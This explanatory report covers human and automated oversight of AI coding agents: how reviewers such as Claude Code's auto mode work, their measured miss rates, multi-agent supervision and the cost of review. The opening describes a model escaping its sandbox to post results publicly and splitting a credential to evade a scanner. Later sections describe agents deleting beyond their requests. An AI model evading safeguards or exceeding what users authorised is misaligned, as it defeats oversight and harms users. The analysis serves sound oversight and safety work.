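Some agents respond to an obstacle by trying harder when they should ask. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods. When it reached the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran, it often looked for a way out, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

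In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but several other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Someone watching would have had an hour to interrupt the model before it posted, but almost no time to act afterward.

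In another case, an automated scanner blocked a step because it contained a credential. The model split the credential into two disguised fragments and rebuilt it only when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole credential. The model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A safeguard that checks one action at a time can miss this, because each step may look acceptable on its own.

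OpenAI paused internal access after incidents like these. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. This is easier than watching for hours, but the user will miss whatever the monitor misses.

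To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to end, but it timed out before it ran, so the low severity rating seems partly due to luck. OpenAI doesn't give a catch rate, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replays, which makes the test harder to interpret.

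OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, though this covers only limited internal use. It deliberately made the first version cautious and has been adjusting it to interrupt less often. In the same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during evaluations.

### Watching several agents at once

All of this becomes harder when an agent hands work to subagents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that one supervisor can't review every decision of a fleet of agents, so the problem becomes deciding which agents deserve attention. Suppose a person supervises twelve subagents and looks at each for ten seconds in turn, returning to each one every two minutes. If one subagent starts a deletion that takes nine seconds at a random moment, there is an 11 in 12 chance that the person is looking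 at a different subagent when it starts.

The paper recommends summaries of each agent's goal, current state, recent actions and pending decisions, with rules for when an agent must call the supervisor. These rules have to balance the delay and distraction of an interruption against the risk of letting the agent continue. A harmful sequence of actions can also be spread across agents. If one subagent finds a password, another opens a connection and a third copies the files, a monitor that reads each subagent's record separately may miss the harm, so it needs the combined record in order.

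A subagent's questions can also fail to reach the user. A subagent that is unsure will usually ask the agent that gave it the task, which may know no more about the user's wishes. If that agent guesses, the subagent receives a confident answer and the user never learns of the doubt. The harness can prevent this by sending certain questions, such as whether the user has authorised a deletion, directly to the user.

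A stop has to reach every subagent too. Stopping the main agent may leave its subagents running, and one of them might restart the work the user just halted. The harness therefore needs a list of everything it has started, including jobs on outside services, and should withdraw the access tokens the subagents share. Even then, the subagents may stop at different points. If one has closed the old customer accounts and another has not finished opening the new ones, the person who pressed stop has to work out which customers have no account.

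## Automated reviewers in place of human approval

People miss many harmful actions when they review an agent's actions one at a time, and they often can't stop a running agent soon enough. Some developers therefore let an automated reviewer decide which actions to allow. Anthropic introduced this in Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026. OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, have their own versions, both called Auto-review.

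### How auto mode decides

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing login test and "tidy up the old branches". Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three groups:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user's own narrow standing rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, so the agent can rewrite the login code without review.
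3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and the handing of work to a subagent. Running the test and deleting the branches both belong here.

The reviewer is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, that checks an action in up to two steps. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. The action runs if it passes this step. Otherwise, the model looks at the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. The test command would probably pass the first step and the branch deletion would probably go on to the second.

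The reviewer's instructions contain more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion, switching off logging and changing shared infrastructure without review. They also list a few exceptions and the places that count as trusted, by default only the project's own code repository. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. A request to "tidy up the old branches" should therefore not authorise the agent to delete forty branches of its own choosing from a shared server.

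When an action is blocked, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer way instead of working around the refusal. Here it might delete only the local branches, or ask which ones the user meant. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software asks the person to decide. If the agent is running with no user interface, the software ends the run instead.

### What the reviewer reads

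The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's reasoning and commentary so that a claim such as "this branch is definitely mine" can't sway the reviewer. It also removes tool results, which may contain prompt injections. If the agent follows an instruction on a web page to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the reviewer sees a tool call that the user never asked for, but not the page that prompted it.

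Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the reviewer worse at judging overeager actions. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested because it was not given the requests.

Hiding the tool results also removes context that the reviewer could use. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the user's job or made up the name. Anthropic accepted this in March but has since restored some of the missing context, using facts that don't depend on the agent's account. By August, the reviewer received the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checked whether code was about to go to a public or a private destination.

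Subagents need an extra check because the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message in a subagent's session, which makes any task look authorised. The reviewer therefore examines the task when the main agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's request. It examines the subagent's actions again when the results come back.

### False blocks and misses

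Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for both steps together:

| Test set | Error measured | Filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

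The slower check makes the system usable. In a session with 200 harmless calls, the filter alone would block about 17, close to the limit of twenty. The two steps together would block fewer than one on average, and the agent usually only has to retry after a false block.

The slower check, in which the model thinks longer, can only release actions that the filter stopped, so it can't reduce the number of misses. It accounted for most of the misses. Of all overeager actions, 17% got through. The filter passed 6.6%, and the slower check released another 10.4% that the filter had flagged.

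The 17% figure represents about nine of 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on this test set, so the result may be worse on new cases. The set contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

### When a related request passes for consent

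In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, as in the "clean up the PR" case, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. Sometimes it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. For example, a reviewer might wrongly treat approval to restart the test server as approval to restart the live server later.

An action can serve the user's goal without the user having accepted its consequences, and longer reasoning seems to help the reviewer find the connection to the goal. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. There may be no good wording, because the conversation often doesn't show what the user accepted. For example, only the user knows whether "the old branches" included those on the server.

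### AmPermBench and its 81% miss rate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests of this kind. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests covering four routine tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests differ in how precisely they are worded, how many targets they could match, and whether they concern a test system or a live one. For instance, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" authorises the agent to cancel one job, but not others with similar names.

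Claude Code attempted 253 actions that would have changed something. By the benchmark's rules, 142 went beyond the request, and auto mode allowed 115 (81%) of those. It also blocked 22 of the 111 actions that stayed within the request.

Much of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected its 52 actions from ordinary work, whereas AmPermBench deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly.

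The benchmark also counts actions that the reviewer never received. The agent carried out 93 of the 253 actions by editing project files, which auto mode allows without review, and 51 of those edits were harmful. The reviewer received the other 160 actions, missing 64 of the 91 harmful ones (70%) and blocking 22 of the 69 harmless ones (32%). So skipped reviews explain only part of the high miss rate.

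The simulation probably exaggerates the problem with file edits. It kept its lists of jobs and stored objects in project files, and the agent edited the list when it couldn't find the expected command. In a real cloud service, deleting a line from a local list would not delete the stored object. The file-deletion job produced 78 of the 115 misses, and the miss rate on the other three jobs is 64%. Still, some companies describe their servers in project files that other software applies to the live system. For them, an unreviewed edit could take a service offline before anybody looks at the version history.

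Counting file edits, auto mode allowed 94% of the harmful actions when the request named a single target and 78% when it covered a broad group. The mix of jobs explains some of this difference, but Ji and colleagues suspect that the reviewer responds to how sweeping a command looks. A command that deletes one colleague's branch looks modest, and the reviewer cannot look up who owns the branch.

For these requests, auto mode was only slightly better than no checks. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks. The results come from one agent model in April 2026, with one run per request, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since. The grader was a language model, which agreed with a human checker on 44 of 50 actions.

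### Harm that the command doesn't show

Auto mode's instructions tell the reviewer to judge the real effect of a command. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer can read the script in the earlier tool call. The reviewer can't do this for a script that was already in the project, because its contents would appear only in a tool result. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a standard command for removing temporary files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command can remove some leftover files in one project and all the source code in another.

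Researchers built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. They paired each task with a harmless version that used the same request and command but a safe tool. Under auto mode, with its built-in reviewer, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers then replaced that reviewer with their own system, Caper, which first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and gives the reviewing model a short report of what changed. With Caper, 6.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Caper blocked 2% of the harmless versions, compared with 4% under auto mode.

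In one case, a command meant to update a database also deleted three of its tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's reviewer refused it because Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

The test ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer and a Chinese model as the agent, so its figures don't measure Anthropic's own configuration. The researchers designed both Caper and the benchmark it did well on. But a reviewer that can't see inside a program will have trouble whichever model it uses. A trial run solves this for files on the agent's machine, but not for a payment or an email, whose effects nobody can roll back.

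### Harm in flagged sessions

These benchmarks show what the reviewer misses on hard cases, but not whether it does better or worse than users in everyday work. Anthropic tried to answer that with real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, where a 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

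Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity. These results agree with the experiment on 1,053 paid testers, with the advantage that these users' own work was at stake.

These users chose their own mode, however, so the work done in each mode may have differed. Anthropic had advised in March that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. If users followed that advice, most sessions in which a mistake could destroy live data would have been manual, and that alone would make manual approval look worse.

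Comparing only flagged sessions can also make auto mode look safer than manual approval when it isn't. Suppose users run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and six in each cause serious harm. If the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, although the two modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic does not publish how many sessions it flagged or graded in each group, so outsiders can't rule this out. It also doesn't report whether it checked the grading model against human graders. The result is some evidence that auto mode does no worse than typical manual approval, but it can't establish that auto mode halves the harm.

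### OpenAI's and Cursor's reviewers

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and, by default, cuts it off from the network. An automated reviewer steps in only when the agent asks to cross that boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but the reviewer approved 713 of them. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

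| | Claude Code's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review | Cursor's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, searching, edits inside the project | Whatever the sandbox permits | Commands on an allowed list or in a sandbox |
| What the reviewer can read | The user's messages and the tool calls, with some added context | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results | The action, the user's request and files in the project |
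| Share of actions blocked | 0.4% of ordinary calls | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| Published miss rate | 17% of 52 real overeager actions | 9.7% of synthetic overeager cases | None |

The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the three products. OpenAI measured its 0.9% refusal rate on requests that users had approved. If users approve by reflex, some of those refusals may have been correct. OpenAI's overeager cases are synthetic because real ones were too rare in its traffic. Synthetic cases may be easier to recognise.

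OpenAI also made the opposite choice from Anthropic about what to hide from the reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer sees the agent's visible updates and the tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. It can check where a job number came from, but it also reads text that an attacker or the agent may have shaped. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the reviewer may approve even a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it. The reviewer must therefore judge consent, which is what auto mode gets wrong most often.

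Cursor uses a small, fast model that can open files before deciding whether to allow a command. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the example of a command that runs a script, where the command's safety depends on the script's contents. Reading the script should help the model catch hidden harm, but it may also lead the model to block more harmless commands. When Wu, Chen and colleagues had a model predict a command's effects from the files the command used, harm fell sharply, but the model still blocked 62% of the harmful commands' harmless counterparts. It blocked only 1% of them when it was told the actual effects.

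Gomes and McPeak took part of their test, 6,122 labelled actions, from about 12 hours of Cursor's own sessions. They ran the same cases repeatedly, and if the reviewer allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, they took this as a sign of unclear instructions. They report that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption, but without a miss rate nobody can tell how much harm the other 93% contain. Cursor has nevertheless made the reviewer the default for new users.

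In adversarial tests, automated reviewers have stopped most attacks but not all of them.

### From Claude Code to other apps

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that it stayed optional for large organisations and on other companies' cloud platforms so that administrators could evaluate it first. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that version 2.1.283 made it the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or in VS Code, a code editor.

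On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their accounts. Anthropic says it has strengthened auto mode across its products, but notes that the data it published in August are specific to Claude Code.

Those results may not carry over to office work. Auto mode skips edits inside a project because programmers can inspect and reverse them, and much office work has no equivalent of version control. Messages to colleagues and changes to shared calendars also affect other people more often than code edits do. For browser use in Claude Cowork, Anthropic keeps some of the older safeguards. The agent still asks the user before it acts on a new website, and automated checks cover each of its actions. Those checks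 have access to the latest screenshot, which provides useful context but can also contain text written by an attacker. Claude Code's reviewer was designed never to read such text.

### Whether this is still human control

Under auto mode, people set the rules in advance and take over when the automated reviewer repeatedly blocks the agent. It is unclear how much of the decision this leaves to them.

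The rules are a form of anticipatory control, like the thresholds for a car's emergency braking, but in practice Anthropic's staff wrote most of them. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website about three satisfied customers, quotes an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health who found that the reviewer needed little adjustment. His only change was to stop it from approving messages to other people. Users who keep the defaults may well get better rules than they would have written, but the developer then mostly decides what is dangerous.

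Users have firmer control over actions they forbid outright. Claude Code applies rules against those actions before the reviewer is involved, so the reviewer cannot override them by misreading the user's consent. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company also mentioned in Vorwerck's article, use such rules to prohibit the most dangerous deletions.

Some rules also restrict the user. Auto mode's reviewer never approves sending code or passwords outside the organisation, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which may refuse again if the company's policy doesn't let users overrule a refusal. In these cases, control belongs to whoever wrote the policy. This makes sense if an attacker or a tight deadline might sway the user.

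Escalation is a limited safeguard because an action reaches a person only if the reviewer recognises a danger. Auto mode would not have escalated the nine or so overeager actions it missed in Anthropic's test. The person may also be asleep. An engineer at Nuro told Vorwerck that he had started an agent at 10 pm and that it worked until 5 am. If auto mode had returned a decision to him at 2 am, the work would have stopped until morning. That would have been safe, but he would then have had to judge a request that followed four hours of unfamiliar work.

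*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends naming the person who owns each consequential decision, so that an escalation can end in a decision someone is accountable for. It adds that listing people in an escalation table doesn't maintain their skills, because someone who receives two escalations a month gets little practice at judging them.

Developers often answer that people still review the finished work. Nuro's agents, for example, leave proposed code changes for engineers to read in the morning. This review is a real human decision if it happens before the change reaches customers, but it comes too late to stop the agent from deleting something overnight. AI may also take over the review. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* has Claude review proposed changes, handle fixes and apply the team's approval policy. A team that used both products could have one AI system write the code,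 another allow the commands and a third approve the result.

When the reviewer allows an action, nobody is in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, and the user is on the loop only if they happen to be watching and have time to react. Delegated review therefore gives humans control over the policy but not over the individual decision. That is enough for running tests or renaming files, where a mistake does little harm and someone can fix it, but not for an irreversible action, because the person learns of it only after it has happened.

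When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it likewise recommended that users still personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto uses auto mode for most work but checks each tool call by hand when a session touches such systems, because "you're still responsible for what happens".

The advice works only if the user knows beforehand that a session is high-stakes. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was trying to fix a credential problem, and a user in auto mode might have seen no reason to switch modes. It is safer for the harness to require a person's approval for certain commands in every mode, because users then don't have to predict which ordinary tasks will reach the live database.

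## Weighing the cost of human review against the harm it prevents

Each command that waits for approval takes a person's time, and most of these commands are harmless. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how often the agent goes wrong, how much harm its mistakes do and how many of them the reviewer catches. A short formula combines these three factors. Nobody knows all of them precisely, but the formula helps show which ones matter.

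Let p be the chance that an action is harmful and L the loss if it goes ahead. Without review, the expected loss per action is p × L. Review replaces this with three smaller costs:

- the cost of the review, c, which is mostly the reviewer's time;
- the loss from harmful actions that the reviewer misses, p × (1 − d) × L, where d is the catch rate;
- the loss from harmless actions that the reviewer refuses, (1 − p) × w × B, where w is the false block rate and B is the value lost by one false block, such as an afternoon's delay.

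Review pays if these three add up to less than p × L. Subtracting the missed harm from both sides leaves:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × w × B

Human review is worthwhile when the harm it prevents exceeds its cost. The robot in the off-switch game faced much the same trade-off when it decided whether to ask a human before acting. If reviewers have no chance of catching a mistake, review isn't worth its cost, however large the possible loss.

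### An invented week of 1,000 actions

All the figures in this example are invented except the catch rate, which comes from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. A company's agents take 1,000 actions a week that need approval. Two of them are harmful, and each would cost $20,000. An employee who costs $90 an hour spends 30 seconds reviewing each action, so a week of reviews takes 8 hours and 20 minutes and costs $750. If the employee catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers did, the reviews prevent an expected 2 × 0.136 × $20,000 = $5,440 of harm.

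So even poor reviewing saves about seven times what it costs. But it still fails to prevent $34,560 of expected harm each week, and the company could use the employee's time better.

Suppose software ranks the actions by risk, and the employee spends ten minutes on each of the 20 riskiest and none on the rest. This takes 3 hours and 20 minutes and costs $300. If the 20 include both harmful actions and the employee catches 70% of them, the reviews prevent $28,000 of harm.

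Both assumptions are optimistic, but the plan doesn't need both to hold. If longer reviews caught only 13.6%, they would prevent the same $5,440 at less than half the cost. If the ranking put only one in five harmful actions into the top 20, reviews with a 70% catch rate would still prevent $5,600.

| Assumptions | Weekly cost | Harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-second reviews of all 1,000 actions | $750 | $5,440 | $4,690 |
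| The same, but each harmful action costs $2,000 | $750 | $544 | −$206 |
| The same, but one harmful action every ten weeks | $750 | $272 | −$478 |
| The same, but 3% of harmless actions refused, at $50 each | $2,247 | $5,440 | $3,193 |
| The same, but each interruption costs two more minutes | $3,750 | $5,440 | $1,690 |
| Two more minutes and a 5% catch rate | $3,750 | $2,000 | −$1,750 |
| Ten-minute reviews of the 20 riskiest | $300 | $28,000 | $27,700 |
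| The same, but the 20 include only one harmful action | $300 | $14,000 | $13,700 |

The row with false blocks matters because Anthropic's experiment didn't measure them. An employee who refused 13.6% of all actions at random would also catch 13.6% of the harmful ones, but would block about 136 harmless actions a week. At $35 each, those false blocks would cancel the whole gain.

The hardest input to estimate is p, the share of actions that are harmful. At a 13.6% catch rate, the 30-second reviews break even when about one action in 3,600 is harmful. A company can't confirm in a week of observation that its agents' rate is lower than that. As a rule of thumb, if n actions have all turned out harmless, the true harmful share could still be as high as 3/n. To rule out the break-even rate, the company would need about 11,000 actions, all checked and found harmless.

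The formula also relies on averages, which suits a company that can absorb a $20,000 loss now and then. But a small business may not survive even one large loss, such as an agent deleting its only customer database. Such a business should set L well above the repair bill, or require approval for these deletions regardless of the formula's result.

Human review is worth less when a cheaper check runs first. If an automated reviewer blocks 89% of the harmful actions, as Anthropic's did in the same experiment, $4,400 of weekly harm remains. The testers refused about 5% of the commands that the software let through, so quick human reviews would prevent only about $230 more harm and would no longer cover their $750 cost. Ten-minute reviews could still be worth the money, but only if the ranking picks out dangers that the automated reviewer missed.

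### When extra prompts lower the catch rate

The calculation so far treats d as fixed, but Anthropic's testers caught less in longer sessions. Suppose one employee answers 200 prompts a day and their catch rate declines in the same way, from 17% of the harmful actions in the first 50 prompts to 5% in the other 150. The average falls to 8%, and the harm prevented in a week falls from $5,440 to $3,200.

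Judging each prompt separately also makes sense. An early prompt prevents 0.002 × 0.17 × $20,000 = $6.80 of expected harm and a late one prevents $2.00, while each costs $0.75. If a harmful action cost only $5,000, an early prompt would prevent $1.70 of expected harm and a late one $0.50, which is less than the prompt costs, so the company should stop asking that employee after 50 prompts.

An employee who reviews fewer actions can catch more of the harmful ones. If the employee sees only the 50 riskiest actions each day, they catch 17% of the harmful ones among them. Reviewing all 200 catches 8%, so the shorter list catches more overall as long as it includes at least 47% of all the harmful actions. Besides taking 30 seconds, each unnecessary prompt therefore makes the employee less likely to notice danger in later ones.

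The sudden drop after 50 prompts is a simplification. Asking less often didn't help in Yan's trial, which had 18 prompts, so the gain may appear only when people face far more.

### Staffing the reviews

Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each make 20 tool calls an hour, for a total of 1,000 calls an hour. If one call in ten needs a two-minute review, the reviews take 200 minutes of work every hour, so the company needs about 3.3 full-time reviewers. Reviewing every call would take about 33 reviewers.

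The 100 requests that arrive each hour are enough work for about 3.3 reviewers, so the company has to choose between hiring three, four or five. Three can handle only 90 requests an hour, so the backlog would grow by ten every hour. Four can keep up on average, but requests arrive unevenly. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and widely varying review times, an agent would wait about two minutes for a review to begin. With five reviewers, the wait drops to about 24 seconds, but each reviewer is idle a third of the time, which may tempt a manager to cut the fifth position.

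Agents can also work through the night. Staffing 3.3 reviewer posts for all 168 hours of a week takes 14 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. In this example, a fully occupied reviewer handles 30 requests an hour and reaches 50 after an hour and 40 minutes. If catch rates fall as they did for Anthropic's testers, the company would be paying mostly for inattentive review.

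Reducing the share of calls that need review helps more than hurrying the reviewers. If 1% of calls need review instead of 10%, the same 50 agents need 20 minutes of review an hour. One person could do that alongside other work, or spend three times as long on each request.

### How many agents one person can supervise

A person in charge of several agents has to do more than answer requests, because they also have to keep track of what each agent is doing. Researchers studied this problem with robots in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the "fan-out" and calculate it as:

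fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is roughly the time a person then needs to get it going again. A car has almost no neglect time, so a driver can manage only one. An agent that works for 28 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention has a fan-out, the number of agents one person can manage, of 30 / 2 = 15. This matches the staffing example, where each agent needs two reviews an hour and 50 agents need 50 / 15 = 3.3 people.

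Doubling the neglect time to 56 minutes raises the fan-out to 29, and so does halving the interaction time to one minute. A clearer approval screen could therefore raise the fan-out as much as a much more independent agent would. But the two quantities affect each other. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic, which might let it run unattended for longer, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator ends up worse off. The same may be true for someone who spends a morning writing a detailed brief for an agent.

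Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood's 2004 paper *Fan-out* divides it into four parts: working out which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, deciding what to do, and giving the command. The first two take longer when there are more robots. If supervising many agents stretches each interaction from two minutes to four, the fan-out in the example falls from 15 to 8. Beyond some number, adding robots stops improving the result and may make it worse.

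Neglect time was also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first measured it by letting robots run in a simulated world until the robots stopped making progress, but this overestimated how long people would leave them alone. Users redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, and gave it short errands because they didn't trust it with long ones. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (dissertation, 2025) argues that the older formulas are too optimistic because they don't separate what the robot can do from how people behave. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report a new model that predicts fan-out more accurately.

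A more serious limitation for AI agents is that the formula uses average neglect time, which doesn't reflect the danger of a single harmful action. In the simplest case, a simulated robot that met a rock stopped and waited for help, whereas an agent about to delete the wrong database performs well until it makes the call. Fan-out estimates how many agents a person can keep productive, which may be many more than they can keep safe unless the harness holds dangerous calls for review.

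### How often to check a long task

When to check an agent's work is a separate question from how many people should check it. If an agent books a trip in twelve steps, the user could check every step, only the result, or something in between. *When Should Users Check?* presents a model for finding the fastest schedule of checks.

The model is based on watching eight people supervise agents through five tasks each. When the result looked wrong, they usually went back to the beginning, read forward until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The model makes four simplifying assumptions:

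1. Each step has a known chance of being correct.
2. After one wrong step, everything that follows is wrong too.
3. A user who checks the work can tell whether it is right.
4. Once the user has confirmed a step, everything before it is correct.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting each step right, and the user checks its work after five steps. The probability that all five are correct is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the user then loses only the time the check took. The probability that the first mistake is at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. The user then also has to inspect three steps and explain the correction, and the agent has to redo steps 3 to 5. The expected time for a check after step 5 is the sum of the times for each possible outcome, weighted by their probabilities.

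The program does this for every possible pair of consecutive checks. It works backwards from the end of the task, where a check is required. For each earlier step, it picks the next check that minimises the total expected time, using the results already found for later steps. If the agent changes its plan after a correction, the program recalculates.

In simulations of a 16-step task, the best schedule included checks at nearly every step when each step was 70% reliable or worse. The number of checks fell quickly as reliability rose above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained. When four unreliable steps were in the middle of a more reliable task, the best schedule had more checks there.

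In a test of the model, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks scheduled by the model and once with a check only at the end. The model's schedule cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. They spent more time confirming in total, but less time searching for errors and waiting for the agent to redo work. Each confirmation was 38% quicker because they had fewer steps to consider.

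Intermediate checks saved more time the earlier the mistake came. They shortened the task by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened the task by 4.5% when it came late.

The 13.5% figure probably overstates the time saved in ordinary use, because every task in the comparison contained an error. About a third of such tasks would contain no errors at the reliability the researchers assumed, and extra checks could only slow those tasks down. The assumption that users recognise a mistake when they check is also optimistic, since the first eight participants missed an error in five of their 40 trials.

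The model counts only time, which is a bigger problem for high-stakes work. It assumes the agent can redo a wrong payment in a few seconds, as it could a badly cropped photograph. At 99% reliability, it would leave the only check until after the money had gone. The cost rule would justify checking earlier. If one step could lose $20,000 and has a 1% chance of being wrong, a reviewer who catches half of such errors prevents $100 of expected loss with a check that costs $0.75. The paper suggests that future work should include costs such as money and risk, and explore compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. As agents become more reliable, saving time will justify fewer checks, and most of those that remain will be there to prevent harm.

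### What companies gain in speed

The main cost of human review is that it interrupts work, and the evidence about this cost is uneven. Anthropic says that among companies on its Team and Enterprise plans that have adopted auto mode, the people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). The company doesn't describe random assignment or explain how it made the comparison, so more productive programmers may have been quicker to switch.

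If removing prompts did cause the whole difference, prompts would be reducing a programmer's potential output by a fifth. For someone who works 40 hours a week at $90 an hour, that lost output is worth $720 a week. At a 13.6% catch rate, the prompts would be worth keeping only if the agent attempted more than about $5,300 of harm a week. Few programmers' agents are likely to be that destructive, so prompting for every action would be hard to justify. Prompts for a few dangerous commands would cost much less and could prevent most of the harm.

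*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on where the extra work goes. It covers 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

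Some of that increase may have other causes. When He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier work and with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was 1.46 times. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only 14% to 18%, and neither result was statistically firm. Developers were not assigned the tools at random, and the early adopters were already far more productive than other developers before they started using AI, which illustrates the problem with Anthropic's figure.

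The company's reviewers could not keep up. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

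Given the growth in volume, the first row implies that about nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before.

Lighter review didn't produce an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers didn't fix bugs after AI-written changes unusually often. By the cost rule, lighter review may have been sensible, since most changes are harmless and a company can usually reverse a bad one. However, He and colleagues point out that their measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. A rare security hole could do enough harm to outweigh all the reviewing time saved, and it might not appear in a study of this length.

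At one company under pressure to double its output, AI-written changes spent about 20% longer between the first human review and the merge than comparable changes by the same author. Another study, which Salerno and colleagues cite, found that changes written with AI were merged faster and received fewer comments. The results may differ because the company wasn't typical. The company study presents its productivity gain as an upper bound, because the company had many new projects and no limits on AI spending.

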